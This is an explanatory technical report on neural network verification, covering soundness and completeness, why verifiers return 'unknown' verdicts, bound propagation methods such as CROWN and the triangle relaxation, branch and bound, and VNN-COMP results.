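# Sound but Incomplete Verifiers and the Meaning of "Unknown" Verdicts

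## What a verifier is asked and the three answers it can give

Neural network verification is a field of computer science that builds programs to prove mathematically how a trained neural network behaves on every input in some range. Testing cannot do this, because it covers only the inputs tried, and the range normally holds far more inputs than anyone could run. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, Lu and colleagues, 2019) traces the first method to 2001, for networks with a single hidden layer, and dates work on non-trivial networks to about 2017. Since 2020, research teams have entered their tools in the annual International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP).

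A verifier is a program that takes a network and a statement about that network and returns one of three verdicts: the statement holds, the statement fails, or "unknown". The "unknown" verdict is common and easy to misread.

### The question

For a verifier, a neural network is a fixed function f that turns one list of numbers into another. Training has already set the constants inside it. The function works in layers: each layer multiplies the incoming list by a table of weights, adds a list of constants called biases, and then applies a simple non-linear function to every entry. Most verification research assumes that this function is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU:

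ReLU(z) = max(0, z)

A node with a positive value passes it on unchanged and counts as active, while a node with a negative value outputs 0 and counts as inactive. Without this step, the whole network would be one linear formula and easy to check.

The rest of the question is an input set D and a property P of the outputs. The verifier is always asked whether f(x) satisfies P for every x in D.

An image classifier might read a picture as a list of pixel values and output one score per label, with the highest-scoring label as its answer. Changes too small for a person to notice can flip that answer. To rule this out around one picture a, an engineer defines D as the set of images in which every pixel value is within some small number ε of its value in a, and P as the statement that the correct label scores higher than all the others. If P holds for every image in D, the classifier is locally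 robust at a. A proof of local robustness at a applies only to the images in D.

The best-known example outside image recognition is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its decision logic was a lookup table of over 2 gigabytes, a concern for certified avionics hardware, so researchers built a prototype that replaces the table with 45 small networks needing less than 3 megabytes. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) evaluates the verifier of the same name on these networks. Each network has 300 ReLU nodes and five inputs: the distance to the intruding aircraft, the angle to it, its heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. The five outputs are scores for "clear of conflict" and for weak or strong turns to either side, and the lowest score determines the advice. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues,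 2025) states the third of the system's properties in plain words, that if the intruder is directly ahead and moving towards the aircraft, the network will not advise "clear of conflict". Before a verifier can check this, somebody has to turn "directly ahead" and "moving towards" into numerical intervals on the five inputs. Those intervals are D, and a proof covers them, not the English sentence.

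A question put to a verifier also has a time limit. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) defines an instance as a network, a specification of inputs and outputs, and a timeout. The competition's ACAS Xu benchmark had 186 instances, each with a timeout of 116 seconds. Four properties applied to all 45 networks, and six more applied to one network each.

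### The verdicts

"Proved" means that no input in D breaks the property. Bunel and colleagues stress that this requires showing that no counterexample can exist, not just failing to find one. "Violated" means that a counterexample exists, and a verifier normally supplies it. "Unknown" covers everything else, including timeouts, exhausted memory and crashes.

Anyone can check a "violated" verdict by running the network on the counterexample. A "proved" verdict is harder to check because it covers all of D, and no single run can confirm it.

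Results tables often print "sat" (satisfiable) and "unsat" (unsatisfiable) instead. "Sat" means that the property is violated and "unsat" means that it holds, the opposite of what a newcomer would guess, because the verifier tries to satisfy a description of a counterexample. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026), which describes the common format for such questions, defines a query as satisfiable if some input makes all of its conditions true at once. As Cordeiro and colleagues point out, a person who wants to prove something about every input must therefore negate it by hand first. For the ACAS Xu property above, the query describes an intruder ahead and closing, together with a network output in which "clear of conflict" has the lowest score, and "sat" means that such an input exists.

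Katz and colleagues used Reluplex to check whether small perturbations around one input point could change the advice of an ACAS Xu network. It returned SAT for perturbations of up to 0.1, 0.075 and 0.05, and UNSAT for 0.025 and 0.01. So no change of up to 0.025 alters the network's advice around that point, but some change no larger than 0.05 does.

### Soundness and completeness

Two words describe how far to trust a verifier. The definitions here follow Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, with an allowance for resources added to completeness:

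- Sound: if the verdict is "proved", then the property is true.
- Complete: if the property is true, then the verdict is "proved", given enough time and memory.

The implications run in opposite directions. Soundness limits what a verifier may claim, and completeness requires it to claim enough. Setting the truth against the verdict gives six combinations:

| | Verdict "proved" | Verdict "violated" | Verdict "unknown" |
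| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Property true** | correct proof | false alarm | missed proof |
| **Property false** | false proof | correct refutation | missed violation |

Only the false proof and the false alarm are false statements. A false alarm that comes with a concrete input is easy to expose, since running the network on that input shows that nothing goes wrong. A false proof is more dangerous because it gives an engineer a reason to stop looking and provides no input to test. For missed proofs and missed violations, the verifier returns "unknown". Someone who receives this verdict cannot tell which row of the table applies, so the verdict alone does not indicate whether the network is safe.

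Not all papers define "sound" and "complete" the same way, so a reader should check each paper's definitions. Bunel and colleagues call an algorithm "unsound" if it can only show some false properties to be false, "incomplete" if it can only show some true properties to be true, and "complete" if it settles every case. A program that searches for counterexamples and returns "unknown" when it finds none is therefore unsound in their scheme. It is still sound by the definitions above, because it never issues a proof and so never issues a false one.

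Writers sometimes use "completeness" to mean something close to soundness. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, observe that testing cannot guarantee the absence of errors and attribute "completeness of the certification procedure" to formal verification. That phrase reads most naturally as the guarantee this report calls soundness. The usage makes sense if the tool's job is to find violations, because a "complete" tool is then one that misses none. Katz and colleagues use another convention, common among logicians, in which soundness requires both SAT and UNSAT answers to be correct, and completeness requires that the procedure can always reach one of them.

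Soundness and completeness are each of little use alone. Three tools at VNN-COMP 2025 settled all 186 ACAS Xu instances, finding 139 properties true and 47 false. A program that always returned "unknown" would be sound, because it would make no false statement about any of them, but it would prove nothing. If it always returned "proved" instead, it would be complete, because every true property would get its proof. It would be right on about three quarters of the instances, but the other 47 proofs would be false.

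Szász and colleagues note that a search for counterexamples becomes a complete verifier if it returns "true" whenever it finds none, because it will never find one where none exists. This verifier is unsound, however, because the search can miss counterexamples that do exist. Some real tools are close to this. SobolBox, an entrant in 2025, estimates a network's range of outputs from sampled inputs, and its description calls its "unsat" answers high-confidence but unsound.

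### Why verifiers stop without an answer

The ideal tool would be sound, complete and quick, but a theorem rules this out for ordinary software. Henry Gordon Rice proved in his 1951 doctoral dissertation that no program can always decide correctly whether an arbitrary program has a given property of behaviour, unless all programs have that property or none do.

If an analyser could always tell whether a program squares its input, we could use it to decide whether any program A halts on any input i. We would write a new program that runs A on i and then returns the square of its own input. The new program squares its input exactly when A halts on i. But no program can decide halting in every case, so any analyser of general software must, on some programs, be wrong, run forever or return "unknown".

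Each neural network described here performs the same fixed number of multiplications, additions and maximums on every input and then stops. Because it has no open-ended loops, the same explanation does not apply to a neural network verifier's unknowns.

A toy network from Bunel and colleagues shows how this helps. It has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between −2 and 2, and two ReLU nodes, a = max(0, x₁ + x₂) and b = max(0, −x₁ − x₂). Its output is y = −a − b, and the property to prove is y > −5. Each node is either active or inactive, so there are four cases. If only a is active, y equals −(x₁ + x₂), and if only b is active, y equals x₁ + x₂. In both cases, y is at least −4. If both are active or both inactive, x₁ + x₂ must be 0, so y is also 0. The property therefore holds in all four cases.

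The same procedure works for any ReLU network, provided that linear inequalities describe the input set and the property. Within one case every ReLU is a plain linear formula, and what remains is a linear program, a system of linear equations and inequalities that computers solve efficiently. A network with n ReLU nodes has at most 2ⁿ cases. That number is finite, so working through them all always gives the right answer, and the question is decidable. (This holds for exact real numbers. Deployed networks compute with rounded ones, and VNN-LIB 2.0 makes the author of a query mark it explicitly if a tool may ignore the difference.)

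For one ACAS Xu network, with 300 nodes, 2ⁿ is about 2 × 10⁹⁰, which is too many cases to check one by one. Better methods skip most of the cases, but there is good reason to doubt that any method can always avoid exponential growth. Katz and colleagues argued that the question of whether a violation exists is NP-complete. NP is the class of yes-or-no questions whose "yes" answers have short proofs that a computer can check quickly, and a fast method for one NP-complete question would give a fast method for every question in the class.

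Their argument turns a logic puzzle into a network. The puzzle, 3-SAT, asks whether some choice of true and false for a set of variables satisfies every clause in a list, where each clause is an "or" of three variables or their negations. Each variable becomes an input between 0 and 1, and the negation of x becomes 1 − x. A clause over q₁, q₂ and q₃ becomes

1 − max(0, 1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃)

which is 1 if at least one of the three is 1, and 0 if all are 0. The output adds up the clauses. To decide whether the output can reach the number of clauses, a verifier has to solve the puzzle. Additional ReLU nodes force the inputs close to 0 or 1, since otherwise setting every variable to one half would satisfy every clause.

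Sälzer and Lange found gaps in this proof and repaired them. Katz and colleagues had argued that the question belongs to NP because one can guess a violating input and check it, but they did not show that such an input can always be written in a reasonable number of digits. Sälzer and Lange instead guess which ReLU nodes are active and solve the remaining linear program. They also fixed the handling of inputs that are only nearly 0 or 1. The question stays NP-hard even with one hidden layer and a single output. It becomes solvable in polynomial time if the number of ReLU nodes stays below a fixed bound, but this helps little with large networks.

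NP-completeness concerns the worst case, so it does not imply that a verifier will fail on any particular network. VNN-COMP 2025 included 100 networks built from 3-SAT puzzles in much this way, of which 50 had violations, and three tools answered all 100 correctly. PyRAT, which its developers describe as complete for ReLU networks given enough time, found all 50 violations but proved only 9 of the 50 true properties.

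For these networks, then, "unknown" comes from approximation and limited computing resources, leaving aside crashes and unsupported features. Many verifiers reason about a relaxation, a simpler model that includes everything the network can do and some things it cannot. In the toy network, a tool that bounds a and b separately finds that each can reach 4, so it can conclude only that y is at least −8 and fails to prove a true property. Developers accept such failures because incomplete verifiers scale significantly better, as *Improved Branch and Bound for Neural Network Verification via Lagrangian Decomposition* (2021) notes.

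Results on ACAS Xu show how budgets and algorithms affect whether a verifier reaches an answer. In 2017, Reluplex timed out on the first property for 4 of the 45 networks, and on the seventh property, which states that the network never advises a strong turn when the vertical separation is large. In 2025, with the networks and properties unchanged, three tools settled all ten properties on every network in the benchmark, within 116 seconds per instance.

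## How approximation produces an unknown verdict

Many verifiers start by calculating a range that is certain to contain every output of the network. If the whole range satisfies the property, the verdict is "proved". If only part of it does, the calculation is inconclusive, because the network may never produce the values that violate the property.

A network small enough to work out by hand makes this concrete. It has one input x between −1 and 1, two ReLU nodes and one output:

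h₁ = max(0, x)
h₂ = max(0, x − 0.5)
y = h₁ − 2h₂

For x below 0, both nodes output 0 and so does the network. Between 0 and 0.5, only h₁ is active, and y = x. Above 0.5, both are active, and y = x − 2(x − 0.5) = 1 − x. The output therefore rises to 0.5 at x = 0.5 and falls back to 0 at x = 1. Its true maximum is 0.5, so "y is at most 0.6" is true and "y is at most 0.4" is false.

### Intervals

Bound propagation methods compute guaranteed lower and upper limits for each node, layer by layer. The simplest of these methods is interval arithmetic. The upper limit of a weighted sum combines the upper limits of inputs with positive weights and the lower limits of inputs with negative weights. If the input z of a ReLU lies between l and u, its output lies between max(0, l) and max(0, u).

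In the example, x lies in [−1, 1], so h₁ lies in [0, 1]. The input of the second node, x − 0.5, lies in [−1.5, 0.5], so h₂ lies in [0, 0.5]. The limits on the output are then

y ≤ 1 − 2·0 = 1
y ≥ 0 − 2·0.5 = −1

Each step is correct, yet the result is far wider than the true range of 0 to 0.5. The upper limit combines h₁ = 1, which requires x = 1, with h₂ = 0, which requires x to be at most 0.5. The intervals don't record that both nodes depend on the same x.

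### Straight lines: CROWN and α-CROWN

Linear bound propagation keeps that record by bounding each node with straight lines instead of constants. *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018) introduced CROWN, a widely used version.

A ReLU node needs no approximation if its input is never negative or never positive. Researchers call such nodes stable. A node is unstable if l < 0 < u, so that its sign is undecided. CROWN then encloses it between two lines:

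αz ≤ max(0, z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), with α between 0 and 1

The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph. The lower line passes through the origin, and any slope α from 0 to 1 keeps it on or below the graph. *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (2026) still applies this pair of lines, in its case to networks that compress data and send it over noisy channels.

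Both nodes in the example are unstable. The formulas give

h₁ ≤ 0.5x + 0.5
h₂ ≥ α(x − 0.5)

To bound y from above, CROWN works backwards from the output. It replaces a node by its upper line where the node has a positive coefficient and by its lower line where the coefficient is negative. In a deeper network it repeats this layer by layer until only the inputs remain. Here one step is enough:

y ≤ (0.5x + 0.5) − 2α(x − 0.5) = (0.5 − 2α)x + 0.5 + α

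The right-hand side is linear in x, so its largest value is easy to find. With α = 0 it becomes 0.5x + 0.5, which reaches its maximum of 1 at x = 1. Plain intervals give the same bound with less work.

The trouble comes from the choice of slope, which CROWN fixes by a rule before it computes the bound. *Automated Verification of Soundness of DNN Certifiers* (Singh, Sarita and colleagues, 2025) uses as its running example a version of DeepPoly, a close relative of CROWN, with a simple rule that sets the lower line of every unstable node to 0. According to *Shifting-based Optimizable Linear Relaxations for General Activation Functions* (2026), most methods choose the lines that leave the smallest area between them. For h₂ that area is 0.5 with α = 0 and 0.75 with α = 0.25, so the smallest-area rule also gives α = 0. That slope is the best choice for h₂ considered alone, but it gives a poor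 bound on the output.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Fast and Complete*, leave the slopes adjustable and improve them by gradient steps, a method now called α-CROWN. Every slope between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, so an unfinished search costs precision but not soundness. In the example, the largest value of the right-hand side over [−1, 1] is

|0.5 − 2α| + 0.5 + α

This equals 1 at α = 0 and 3 at α = 1, where linear bounds do much worse than intervals. The best slope is 0.25, where x cancels out and the bound is 0.75 everywhere. No fixed rule for the slopes is best on every network. Zhang and colleagues measured improvements of up to 26% for CROWN over an older method, Fast-Lin, in their experiments. But Fast-Lin requires the lower line to be parallel to the upper one, so it would have used 0.25 for h₂ and beaten CROWN on this network.

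### The triangle

Two lines are not the most that a verifier can say about a single node. Ehlers (2017), in *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks*, uses three constraints at once:

h ≥ 0
h ≥ z
h ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

These constraints enclose a triangle when h is plotted against z. The triangle is the smallest convex region that contains the ReLU's graph between l and u. A region is convex if it contains the whole straight segment between any two of its points. Because the constraints are linear, a linear program can find the largest output they allow. Ehlers takes the first values of l and u from interval arithmetic, then solves further linear programs to tighten them for each node. The process can be repeated.

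To make h₁ − 2h₂ as large as possible, the program sets h₁ to its upper limit, 0.5x + 0.5, and h₂ to its lower limit, the larger of 0 and x − 0.5. The maximum is y = 0.75, reached at x = 0.5, where h₁ = 0.75 and h₂ = 0.

This matches the bound from α-CROWN because, as Xu and colleagues explain, the best slopes give exactly the optimum of the linear program when both methods use the same l and u. α-CROWN is faster because its steps run in parallel on graphics processors. It can also give a tighter bound than a linear program whose l and u stay fixed, since it can adjust slopes to tighten those limits too.

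### One verdict for a true and a false statement

The bounds decide the following statements about the example:

| Method | Upper bound on y | "y ≤ 0.8" (true) | "y ≤ 0.6" (true) | "y ≤ 0.4" (false) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Intervals | 1 | unknown | unknown | unknown |
| CROWN, slope 0 | 1 | unknown | unknown | unknown |
| α-CROWN, slope 0.25 | 0.75 | proved | unknown | unknown |
| Triangle | 0.75 | proved | unknown | unknown |
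| Exact calculation | 0.5 | proved | proved | violated |

An upper bound of 0.75 on y is compatible with a true maximum of 0.5, 0.7 or 0.75. If the true maximum is 0.5, then "y ≤ 0.6" is true and "y ≤ 0.4" is false, but the bound is too loose to prove the first or refute the second.

The triangle relaxation reaches 0.75 at a point the real network never produces. At x = 0.5, the network has h₁ = 0.5, but the relaxation allows h₁ = 0.75. That 0.75 is a weighted average of the node's outputs at x = −1 and x = 1, which are 0 and 1, with weights of one quarter and three quarters. Averaging the two inputs with the same weights gives x = 0.5. If h₂ had to follow the same average, it would be 0.375 and y would be 0. But the relaxation constrains each node separately, so it can combine the averaged h₁ with the real value of h₂ at x = 0.5.

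These extra points do not make a verifier unsound. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) states that a relaxation may add activations that no input can produce, but must never exclude a real one. If every point in the larger set satisfies the property, so does every real behaviour. However, a point in the larger set can violate the property even when no real behaviour does, so a tool that reported every such point as a violation would raise false alarms.

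A verifier can run the network on the input from the relaxed solution. At x = 0.5 the real output is 0.5, which refutes "y ≤ 0.4". The same output satisfies "y ≤ 0.6", but doesn't prove that the statement holds for every input. This quick test can therefore disprove some false statements that would otherwise be reported as "unknown", but proving the true ones requires a tighter bound.

Unresolved cases on real networks are also a mixture of true and false robustness claims. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) reports the best possible triangle bounds for classifiers of MNIST handwritten digits. For one normally trained network with two hidden layers of 100 nodes, the paper tested whether changing each pixel by at most 0.02 could produce a wrong label. The triangle bounds proved robustness for 73.6% of the test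 images and left 26.4% unresolved. An exact method with a one-hour limit proved 86.5% robust and found violations for 10.2%, counting images that the network already misclassified. The 26.4% that the triangle bounds left unresolved therefore included 12.9 percentage points where the network was robust, 10.2 where it was not, and 3.3 that the exact method also left unresolved.

### Why larger networks give looser bounds

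The error at one unstable node has a simple size. The upper line is furthest from the ReLU's graph at z = 0, where the gap is

−l·u/(u − l)

The gap is 0.5 for h₁ and 0.375 for h₂, and doubling both limits doubles it. A larger input set therefore loosens the approximation both by widening the triangles of already unstable nodes and by making more nodes unstable.

The errors can also add up across nodes. If a network contains 100 copies of the example, each with its own input, and sums their outputs, the true maximum is 50 and the triangle bound is 75. The relative error is the same as for one copy, but the absolute error is now 25. If the property requires the output to stay below 60, it holds with a margin of 10, but a verifier using the triangle bound can't prove it and returns "unknown".

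Approximation errors can also compound with depth, because each layer's limits depend on the limits before it. Suppose the example feeds a third node, h₃ = max(0, y − 0.6). Since y never exceeds 0.5, this node is always inactive and should need no approximation. But a verifier that has only established y ≤ 0.75 has to allow for an input of up to 0.15. It therefore treats h₃ as unstable, approximates it with another triangle and passes the new error on to the next layer. With interval bounds, the input could be as high as 0.4. Salman and colleagues list this recursion as one of three sources of looseness, along with the loss at every unstable node and the use of separate limits for nodes in the same layer.

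That third source can outweigh the others. Separate limits on n nodes describe a box, and the real values may fill only a small part of it. *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* (Chiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies input sets that are balls, which limit the total distance from an image instead of the change in each pixel. In n dimensions, the corners of the smallest box around a ball are √n times as far from the centre as the ball's surface, or ten times as far when n is 100. α-CROWN then has to draw lines that hold over the whole box.

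On one MNIST network trained to resist attacks, α-CROWN proved none of the test images robust at a radius of 0.25, although attacks failed on 98.5% of them. The method of Chiu and colleagues, which tracks the shape of the set of possible values as each layer transforms it, proved 90.5% robust, and 96.5% with case splitting. Nearly all of α-CROWN's "unknown" verdicts on that network therefore concerned true statements. Without splitting, the newer method took an average of 4.4 seconds per image, compared with 2.5 for α-CROWN, which suggests that the shape of the relaxation limited α-CROWN more than the computing budget did.

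### The barrier for single nodes

Salman and colleagues showed that there is a limit to how far better algorithms of the CROWN kind can close the gap. They put the existing methods based on linear relaxation into one framework, in which a verifier relaxes each layer's non-linear step separately, and identified the tightest bound that any method in the framework can reach. For ReLU networks, this is the triangle bound, with l and u as tight as the triangle itself can make them. They also proved that a popular alternative, which solves the problem's mathematical dual, has the same limit, which they named the convex relaxation barrier.

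Testing whether the barrier matters in practice meant computing the optimal bound, which took more than 22 years of processor time on a cluster of 1,000 machines. On the network described above, a fast approximate method left 35.1% of images unresolved, and the optimal bound still left 26.4%. For a network of the same size trained with such relaxations in mind, the optimal bound left 17.2% unresolved at a pixel change of 0.1, while the exact share of images with violations was 14.5%. The barrier is therefore a serious obstacle for networks that were not designed to be verified, but designing a network for verification makes it smaller.

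A related line of research asks which functions a triangle relaxation can bound exactly if the engineer is free to choose the network. For functions of one input, rewriting the network can help. On the interval [−1, 1], the example computes the same function as

y = max(0, x − 2·max(0, x − 0.5))

The inner node is at least 0 and at least x − 0.5, so x minus twice that node is at most 0.5. The outer ReLU cannot raise this bound, and the triangle bound on y is exactly 0.5. A verifier that returned "unknown" for "y ≤ 0.6" on the first network returns "proved" on the second, although both networks give the same output for every allowed input. The verdict therefore depends on both the function and how the network computes it.

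This remedy fails for some functions of two inputs. *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (Mao, Zhang and Vechev, 2024) cites a result by Baader and colleagues from the same year that no ReLU network computing the larger of two numbers has exact triangle bounds. The obvious network for this function is x₂ + max(0, x₁ − x₂). When both inputs lie between 0 and 1, its true maximum is 1, but the triangle relaxation gives an upper bound of 1.5.

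### Relaxing nodes together

Since separate treatment discards the links between nodes, a natural remedy is to put some links back. *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2019), a survey, already notes that node-by-node triangles are not the tightest convex relaxation of a layer for this reason. In the worked example, one joint constraint is enough:

3h₁ − 2h₂ ≤ x + 1

The real network satisfies it for every x in [−1, 1], with equality at −1, 0.5 and 1. The false solution with x = 0.5, h₁ = 0.75 and h₂ = 0 does not, because the left side is 2.25 and the right side 1.5. Together with the earlier line h₂ ≥ 0.25(x − 0.5), the constraint gives

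y = (3h₁ − 2h₂)/3 − (4/3)h₂ ≤ (x + 1)/3 − (x − 0.5)/3 = 0.5

This is the exact maximum, so the verifier can now prove "y ≤ 0.6".

Dependencies of this kind are easy to build into a test. *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues, 2026) constructs networks whose robustness can be proved by hand, so every "unknown" verdict on them is a missed proof. Some of these networks use pairs of ReLUs that share an input but have different biases. The difference max(0, s + b) − max(0, s + c) is never negative when b is larger than c, but relaxing each ReLU separately may give it a negative lower bound. The two nodes of the example form such a pair. Their difference, h₁ − h₂, is never below 0, but the triangle relaxation gives it a lower bound of −0.25.

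Joint constraints take a lot of computation because there are so many of them. In the form used by Shmuel and Katz (2026) in *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*, d nodes produce 3ᵈ − 2d − 1 combinations, which is 4 for two nodes, 20 for three and 72 for four. They therefore apply joint constraints only to two or three nodes that seem to matter most. This version of their verifier solved 245 of 272 questions about networks with piecewise linear functions, with a limit of 14,100 seconds each. The version with single-node bounds solved 174, and one with joint constraints for nearly all nodes solved only 40.

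Those totals need careful reading because 65 of the 71 additional solutions came from a single network. The version that solved 40 was also Shmuel and Katz's own implementation, so its result is weak evidence of how specialised multi-neuron tools would perform. On a smaller group of 36 questions, involving functions such as softmax, that version solved them all, compared with 29 for the selective version and 10 for single-node bounds. Tighter bounds can be worth computing when the verifier has time.

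*The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) also gets past the original barrier, with less computation. It still relaxes one node at a time, but it relates the node's output to its individual inputs, whereas the triangle uses only their weighted sum. For the larger-of-two-numbers network, one such constraint is max(0, x₁ − x₂) ≤ 1 − x₂. Adding x₂ to both sides gives a maximum output of exactly 1.

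None of this removes the problem altogether. Mao and colleagues proved that even the best joint relaxation of every node in each layer can miss by an arbitrarily large amount, and they checked their proofs in the Lean proof language. Their example has a first layer with two outputs, u₁ and u₂. The pairs (2, 0) and (0, 2) can both occur, but whenever both outputs are positive their sum is at most 1, so (1, 1) cannot. The remaining layers compute

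|u₁ − 1| + |u₂ − 1|

which is at least 1 for every real pair. But (1, 1) lies halfway between (2, 0) and (0, 2), so every convex set that contains those two contains it as well. The formula is 0 there, and no layer-by-layer relaxation can prove a lower bound above 0. Multiplying the output by a large constant makes the error as large as one likes. Relaxing several layers together does not help in general either: for any fixed fraction of the layers short of all of them, some network defeats the method.

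Mao and colleagues conclude that a complete verifier cannot rely on convex relaxation alone and should use it as a subroutine. The strongest tools work this way. α,β-CROWN, which won the competition reported in Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, computes bounds with CROWN and α-CROWN and tightens them with additional constraints. If the bounds are still too loose, it splits the question into cases. In the worked example, splitting at x = 0 and x = 0.5 makes both nodes stable in every case, so the bound of 0.5 follows without approximation.

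## Why complete methods still run out of time

When its bounds are too loose to settle a question, a complete verifier splits the question into smaller ones, where the same bounding method gives tighter bounds, and continues until it has settled every part. This method, called branch and bound, always reaches a verdict on a ReLU network if it has enough time and memory, but it often doesn't reach one within a fixed limit.

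### Branch and bound

The verifier keeps a list of open cases. At the start the list has one entry, the whole input set. *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) sets out the loop in its general form:

1. Select an open case.
2. Compute bounds on the output for that case alone. If they prove the property there, remove the case from the list.
3. If the bounds are inconclusive, split the case in two and put both halves on the list.

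*Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2025) lists three ways the search can end: every case is proved, some case contains a real counterexample, or time runs out. A single open case prevents a proof, so a verifier that has proved 9,999 of 10,000 cases when time runs out must still return "unknown".

In the worked example, where y = h₁ − 2h₂ and x is between −1 and 1, the triangle relaxation gave an upper bound of 0.75. That is too loose to prove y ≤ 0.6. Suppose the verifier splits on the sign of x, which decides whether h₁ is active.

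If x ≤ 0, both nodes output 0, so y = 0.

If x ≥ 0, then h₁ = x exactly, and only h₂ still needs an approximation. Its lower line with slope 0.5 gives

y ≤ x − 2·0.5·(x − 0.5) = 0.5

The bound over both cases is 0.5, which is the true maximum. One split has proved "y ≤ 0.6", and even "y ≤ 0.5".

The number of splits a verifier needs depends on where it splits. If the slope of h₂ were fixed at 0, as in the simplest methods, the second case would give only y ≤ x, a bound of 1, and the verifier would have to split again. If it split at x = 0.5 instead, where h₂ changes state, even this method would succeed without another split. Below 0.5, h₂ is 0 and the upper line of h₁ is (x + 1)/3, which is at most 0.5. Above 0.5, both nodes are active and y = 1 − x, which is also at most 0.5.

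### Splitting inputs or splitting nodes

A verifier can also ignore the nodes and repeatedly cut the input range in half. With plain interval bounds, proving "y ≤ 0.6" takes five cuts and leaves six pieces, most of them near x = 0.5. "y ≤ 0.5" is also true, but this method never proves it, because the piece that starts at x = 0.5 and has width w always gets an upper bound of 0.5 + w, however small w is.

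Input splitting needs some margin between the true output and the limit. *ReachLipBnB* (2022) proves that its version reaches any chosen accuracy ε once the pieces have a diameter of at most 2ε/L, where L is an upper bound on how fast the quantity of interest can change, so it will eventually prove any property that holds with some margin. The amount of computation depends on the number of inputs, since halving the width of the pieces in every direction doubles their number once for each input. This multiplies the number of pieces by 32 for the five inputs of ACAS Xu and by 2³⁰⁷² for a small colour image.

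Node splitting avoids this problem. Each split fixes one ReLU as active or inactive, so the search must end by the time no unstable ReLUs remain. According to its developers' description in Ladner and colleagues, PyRAT splits inputs on small problems and ReLU nodes on larger networks. Node splitting needs bounds that account for the new constraint, such as x ≥ 0 in the example. The β in α,β-CROWN refers to the technique that includes these constraints in bound propagation.

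Functions such as softmax have no linear pieces, so fixing a finite number of nodes does not make the problem exact. The leading tools can still split the range of such a function, but the argument that guarantees termination for ReLU networks does not apply.

### How the number of cases grows

If the bounds fail on every case, each round of splits doubles the number of cases, so there are 2ᵏ after k rounds. A verifier that handles 1,000 cases per second needs about 17 minutes for 20 rounds and 12 days for 30. Ten times as much time allows only three or four more rounds.

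Most searches stay far below this worst case because the bounds settle many cases early. The depth varies widely, even among networks of the same size. *Fast Neural Network Verification via Shadow Prices* (2019) measured it on ACAS Xu with a limit of three hours per network. On the fourth property, its method solved all 42 networks at an average depth of 0.85 splits. On the second property, the average depth was 14.3 splits and 2 of 34 networks timed out, while an alternative splitting rule averaged 17.9 splits and timed out on 4. The averages for the second property exclude the networks that timed out, so the hardest searches probably went deeper.

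Developers try to limit this growth in several ways. Some methods compute quick bounds for each possible split and choose the most useful split. *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes* (2025) processes cases in batches and derives extra constraints from the search, which tighten the bounds in the remaining cases. The order-leading method mentioned earlier searches first where a counterexample seems likely. This can save a great deal of time when the property is false, but if the property is true, the verifier still has to close every case, regardless of order.

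Work done before a timeout can still be useful. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) describes a method that saves the unresolved cases and starts from them on a later, related query. This usually speeds up verification, but a very long list of saved cases can slow it down.

Even with these improvements, a complete verifier still needs enough time and memory, so it may not reach an answer within a limit of 100 seconds. Completeness means that the method can decide any problem it is designed for if given enough of both, but it doesn't predict whether a particular run will finish.

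### Reasons for an unknown verdict

An exhausted search is only one cause of "unknown", and the causes mean different things:

| Reason | What it tells the user | Possible next step |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Loose bounds, no splitting | This relaxation is too weak; the property may still be easy to settle | Run a tool that splits |
| Timeout | The search was too large for this method and limit; the property may be true or false | Try another tool or splitting rule before adding time |
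| Memory exhausted | The network, or the list of open cases, did not fit | Use smaller batches or a larger machine |
| Unsupported operation | Nothing about the property | Change the tool or rewrite the network |
| Numerical trouble | The output may lie very close to the limit | Recheck the doubtful input at higher precision |
| Crash | Nothing about the property | Fix the software and repeat the run |

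Unsupported operations are an engineering limitation. In 2026 the tool Bright handled only fully connected and convolutional networks with ReLU, and SobolBox returned "unknown" for any network with more than 21,201 effective inputs because of a limit in its sampling method. Numerical problems typically appear when a solver returns a counterexample that does not violate the property when run through the network. Bunel and colleagues did not count such a case as solved, even if the property was false. They also capped memory at 20 gigabytes, so a different machine could have changed some of their verdicts.

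The reasons verifiers fail to answer differ greatly between tools. Troxell and colleagues ran five verifiers on 225 of their provably robust instances. α,β-CROWN failed to answer 32, all because of timeouts or "unknown" results. nnenum failed to answer 122, but 77 of those were errors or unsupported networks, so counting all 122 as hard instances would misjudge both the tool and the networks.

### How often it happens

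The regular track of VNN-COMP 2026 had 3,373 instances in 24 benchmarks, which are sets of related questions. α,β-CROWN settled the most, 3,164, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The remaining 209 (6.2%) include one answer that the organisers marked as incorrect. Vibecheck came second with 3,108, and PyRAT third with 2,679.

α,β-CROWN settled every instance in 13 of the 24 benchmarks, and 190 of the 209 instances it left unsettled were in five image benchmarks. The largest group was in the benchmark for vision transformers, image classifiers that use softmax, where it left 77 of 200 instances unsettled. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200, and nobody produced a counterexample. But the organisers penalised ACT for ten results elsewhere, which is a reason to be cautious about those proofs.

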